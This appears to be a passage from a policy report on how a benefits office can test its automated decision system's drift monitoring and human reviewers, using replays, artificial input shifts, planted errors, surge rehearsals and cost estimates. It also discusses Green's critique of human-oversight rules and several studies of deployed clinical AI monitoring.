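Suppose an earlier cut in the income limit caused a silent failure, and the office has kept that winter's files. Staff work out the right answer to each claim, then run the files through the system in the order they arrived. They count the wrong decisions that go out each day and note when the alarm goes off. Because the alarm depends on 100 randomly chosen checks a day, they should repeat the random draw perhaps 1,000 times and report the range of delays before the alarm goes off.

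*READY or Not* explains when one set of saved runs is enough to test many thresholds. This works if the system finishes its work before anyone decides whether to defer the case. But if a caseworker can correct an income figure halfway through and the software uses the correction in later steps, the saved runs no longer match what would happen. The office then has to run the process again, with people or a simulation of them.

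A replay shows whether the threshold and the trigger would have worked for one shift. The result will look too good if the software learned from the same files, or if someone set the trigger after studying them. A replay also can't test the reviewers, because saved runs contain no human decisions on claims that only the new threshold would send to them.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts through two commercial AI products and a monitoring platform. The platform's maker led the study. At one trust, the platform marked 78 of 898 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. The researchers had used the same images to set the limit for this, at a level that almost one in ten would exceed, so the count is not evidence of a shift. Charts tracking how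 often the products reported each finding raised four alarms, some of which may be due to chance. The images contained no known shift, so the study could show that the monitoring ran, but not that it would detect a real failure.

The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers did not collect it in time at the other trust. An office that wants to replay a shift later has to keep its records much longer.

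### Changing the inputs on purpose

Old files may not contain the kind of shift the office fears, but staff can create one. They can add riders' claims until they make up a quarter of the intake, remove the second page of every tenancy agreement, or apply a lower income limit to old files and work out the new correct decisions. Because staff know when the change began and how large it is, they can find the smallest change that sets off the alarm and count the wrong decisions made before the alarm goes off.

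*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a framework called Augur that does this during development. It introduces changes in the share of each outcome or in the mix of inputs, then compares several statistical measures of change with the resulting loss of accuracy. One measure, KL divergence, is closely related to the population stability index and could give an early warning. Another, energy distance, gave steadier evidence over time of a lasting decline. An office would therefore do better to choose an input monitor by testing candidates on its own claims than to copy a limit from a bank.

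This method tests only the changes somebody has thought of, and artificial changes are usually simpler than real ones. A real wave of riders might bring unfamiliar payslips, shared flats and gaps in employment at once. Changing a file can also change the right answer. If a page of the tenancy agreement is missing, the office should probably ask the tenant for it, so a system that still pays the claim should not get credit for matching the original decision.

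### Planting errors in the queue

Seeded errors may help keep reviewers alert, and they measure how many errors reviewers catch. The EDPS describes their use in X-ray security screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells operators whether they caught or missed each one.

The benefits office could plant wrong decisions among the claims that caseworkers audit, and remove them before any letter or payment goes out. If caseworkers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If they catch 16 of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a good team from a poor one.

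Invented errors planted as a test may be easier to catch than the system's own. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio compares the miss rates for the two kinds, so to calculate it the office also has to plant genuine errors from past audits. Ghanem also advises keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly.

A good test result shows that reviewers can find known kinds of error at their normal pace. They might still miss kinds that nobody has discovered yet, or do worse when the queue doubles.

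### Rehearsing a surge

In a rehearsal, the manager receives a mock alarm and must get extra reviewers working. The staff decide copies of closed claims with known answers, so no tenant waits or gets a wrong decision. The office can test the threshold, the trigger and the reviewers in sequence by using the claims that the system deferred during a replayed shift and planting some errors among them.

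Someone should record when the alarm reached a person with the authority to act, when the system stopped deciding the affected claims, and when the first extra reviewer completed a claim. The number of claims completed each hour and the share decided correctly show whether the office's figure for review capacity is realistic. If the office depends on a supplier's emergency line, staff should call it during the rehearsal to find out how long they are kept on hold, which San Francisco's dispatchers learned about Waymo's line during a real blackout.

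The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a reason to practise working without automated systems. The EDPS attributes the crash partly to pilots who relied on systems they didn't understand well enough and who were poorly prepared to fly manually when those systems failed.

Ghanem also recommends drills in which staff stop the system and log how long it takes. The paper reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence on how well a drill predicts performance in an emergency. Staff who know they are in a drill may try harder than usual, and a one-day drill can't show how accurate they would be after two weeks of overtime. A drill also can't reproduce a flood that keeps people at home, although the manager can simulate the absences by crossing a third of the names off the staff list before the drill starts.

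### Five figures to report

| Measure | How the office can obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated error rate, with its uncertainty | Confirmed errors in a random sample of automatic decisions | 12 errors in 300 checks, or 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 7% |
| Time from shift to alarm | Replays and artificial changes, where staff know the start date | 3 days |
| Time from alarm to working review | Rehearsals and real alarms | 2 days |
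| Share of errors caught | Planted errors, including the system's own past errors | 80 of 100 |
| Override rate, next to the machine's measured error rate | A second person decides a sample of deferred claims without seeing either answer | 20% overridden, 20% wrong |

The two figures in the last row match, but the review could still be poor. The system's suggestions are wrong on 600 of the 3,000 deferred claims. Suppose caseworkers change 600 suggestions, but only 450 of those were wrong. They would leave 150 errors in place and introduce 150 new ones, so only 90% of their decisions would be right. The office should therefore also report how many of the overrides were correct.

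An override rate is even harder to interpret without the system's own error rate. For example, the EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

Luis and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked four readers at each of two trusts to accept or reject AI results over three months. Agreement with the AI showed no consistent change at one trust, but at the other the fitted trend rose from about 70% to just over 80%. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they couldn't tell whether those readers had learned to trust a good product or had become less critical.

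### What each day of delay costs

If the system keeps deciding riders' claims until the extra reviewers start work, the harm from a shift is

extra wrong decisions = extra errors per day × (days to alarm + days to working review)

For the silent failure, this is 210 × (3 + 2) = 1,050 errors. The wait for the alarm accounts for 630 and the search for reviewers for 420. Saving a day at either stage prevents 210 errors, worth €105,000 at €500 each, so the decision depends on the cost of saving that day.

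The office could cut the first delay from three days to one by checking 300 automatic decisions a day instead of 100. In a shift like this one, that would prevent 420 errors and save €210,000. But 200 extra reviews at €10 each would cost €2,000 every working day, or €500,000 a year, so the change would pay for itself only if such shifts happened more than twice a year. The office would also face two or three false alarms a year instead of about one, because it would test 250 separate periods instead of 83. Adding checks only when signals that cost less to monitor change would be far less expensive, but it wouldn't help with a shift that leaves those signals unchanged.

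The second delay is cheaper to shorten. If two rehearsals a year each took a tenth of the caseworkers away from their normal work for a day, the office would lose 660 reviews, worth €6,600. Rehearsals that cut the response from two days to one would pay for themselves even if a shift like this came only once in 15 years. These prices are invented, but the difference is large enough that fairly big changes to them wouldn't alter the conclusion.

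The manager can prevent more errors by putting riders' claims on hold as soon as the alarm goes off. About 3,500 claims would then wait one or two days for the reviewers to start. If a day's wait costs a claimant €1.25, as in the earlier example, the delay would cost less than €7,000 in total, while the 420 errors prevented by the hold would have cost €210,000. The true cost of the delay would be higher, because the backlog would take time to clear and some tenants can't wait even two days for money.

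After the reviewers start work, about 96 riders' claims a day will still go wrong by the earlier estimate if the reviewers see the system's suggestions, compared with about 53 if they don't. Over 20 working days, the difference is about 860 errors, almost as many as the two delays caused together.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Rules that require human oversight rarely require tests like these. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Green found that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. People often follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. For example, judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode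 recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

Green argues that these rules can therefore do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about it. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentencing, and so has no use, unless it changes some sentences. If the court doubted the tool's quality, it should have examined the tool itself more closely.

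The rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly argues that users of AI agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures others caused. It calls for the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight.

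Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show that its planned oversight works. Developers would test people and the algorithm together in the laboratory, first with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency could adopt the system only if it improved decisions and people could provide the oversight expected of them. The agency would also need a plan to keep monitoring both after adoption. The public or an elected body would then review the evidence and approve or reject the system, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decides whether departments may use surveillance technology.

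Green argues that even effective oversight would not justify every system. A reviewer who corrects every false match in police facial recognition does not address the objection that police should not be scanning faces at all.

### The cost of proof, and other replies

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that proving human oversight works is expensive, because a proper test needs specialists in human behaviour and often several studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. A checklist costs much less, but an organisation could tick every box, including training and a stop button, without its reviewers catching any errors. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and running experiments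 where it leaves doubt.

Cost is a weak reason for the benefits office not to run the test. Reviewing 100 planted errors takes €1,000 of caseworkers' time, plus the work of preparing them. A town that handles 50 claims a week would need months to plant that many without filling its queue with fake claims. It could share a test with other towns if their caseworkers and claims are similar enough.

Human oversight can be tested on a large scale. The EDPS describes a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from a fairer or a less fair AI system. The test revealed two problems that a checklist probably would not have: the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

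Another reply is that people may make worse decisions without the algorithm. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, and does not want governments to reject them altogether. For decisions that need little discretion, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of the deciding, since too much human involvement could make the results worse.

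The number of errors the office makes depends heavily on its reviewers. If caseworkers who are right 97% of the time decided all 10,000 claims, they would make 300 errors a day. The threshold system and the caseworkers together make 160, so delaying the system for a year to prove that oversight works would lead to about 35,000 extra errors for claimants. But if the system's suggestions lowered the caseworkers' accuracy on deferred claims to 90%, the total would rise to 370 a day, which is worse than having no system. The office has to test its reviewers to know which case applies. A fair test compares the whole arrangement with the process it would replace, because reviewers who miss some errors may still be part of an improvement.

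Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve people. *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (Goldenfein, 2026) notes that scholars also value human agency in itself and having someone responsible for the result, though these benefits are hard to demonstrate. A legislature could reasonably insist on a human decision before anyone loses a home, even if tests found no gain in accuracy. It should then be open about its reason and not present the reviewer as protection against errors. Human intervention also carries risks, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that good oversight should reduce these as well as the machine's.

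### Studies that follow a system from shift to outcome

The best evidence would come from following one real system through a change in its inputs, an alarm, a human decision and the result for the people affected. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) comes close with its account of 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its radiology departments and that together run more than 10,000 times a week.

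Weekly counts showed that two of the algorithms had stopped running. The first, which traces nerve pathways in brain scans, stopped because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, and the software that sends images to each algorithm no longer recognised them. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until engineers updated the rules. The second, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had been cut off by a change in the clinic's computer systems. The clinic retired it because it was already using a suitable alternative.

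Cook and colleagues also measured turnaround time when people take over from an algorithm. Theirs outlines arteries in the head and neck, and it often failed, so specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch. The median turnaround was then 44 minutes, compared with 19 when they could start from the algorithm's version.

All of these failures were visible because the algorithm produced no output. Counting runs would not reveal an algorithm that kept running but gave confident wrong answers. The clinic's monitoring also covers use, failures, changes in the data and staff feedback, but not patient outcomes.

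Other studies cover less of the sequence. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found fairly little drift from 2016 to 2019, before the pandemic, in a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. It recommends regular audits and real-time alerts to users, but Luis and colleagues did not evaluate any corrective action. At the University of Michigan, hospital staff did respond to a shift by pausing sepsis alerts, but the later study counted alerts without measuring their accuracy, so it can't show whether the pause helped patients. Solozobov's test on card payments used artificial shifts and simulated delays.

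None of these studies follows a single system from a shift to the outcome for the people affected. The review by Nirujan and colleagues suggests that this gap extends beyond these examples. The 44 studies it covers, on responsible AI in working systems, rarely connect monitoring signals, human responsibility and evidence of compliance in one process. Few tested their methods in realistic, long-term use. The two people screening the full papers often disagreed at first about which ones qualified, so the selection involved a lot of judgment.

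Missing records make such studies harder. *From model failure to system harm* reports that data on medical software updates are incompletely linked to data on problems that appear after a device reaches the market. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that once software reports X-rays alone, hospitals lose the audits that look for discrepancies in radiologists' reports. It suggests instead auditing a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

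The benefits office could avoid this gap by numbering every alarm and recording the number on each affected claim. Its records would then link the software version, the time of the alarm, the caseworker's decision and any later appeal or correction.
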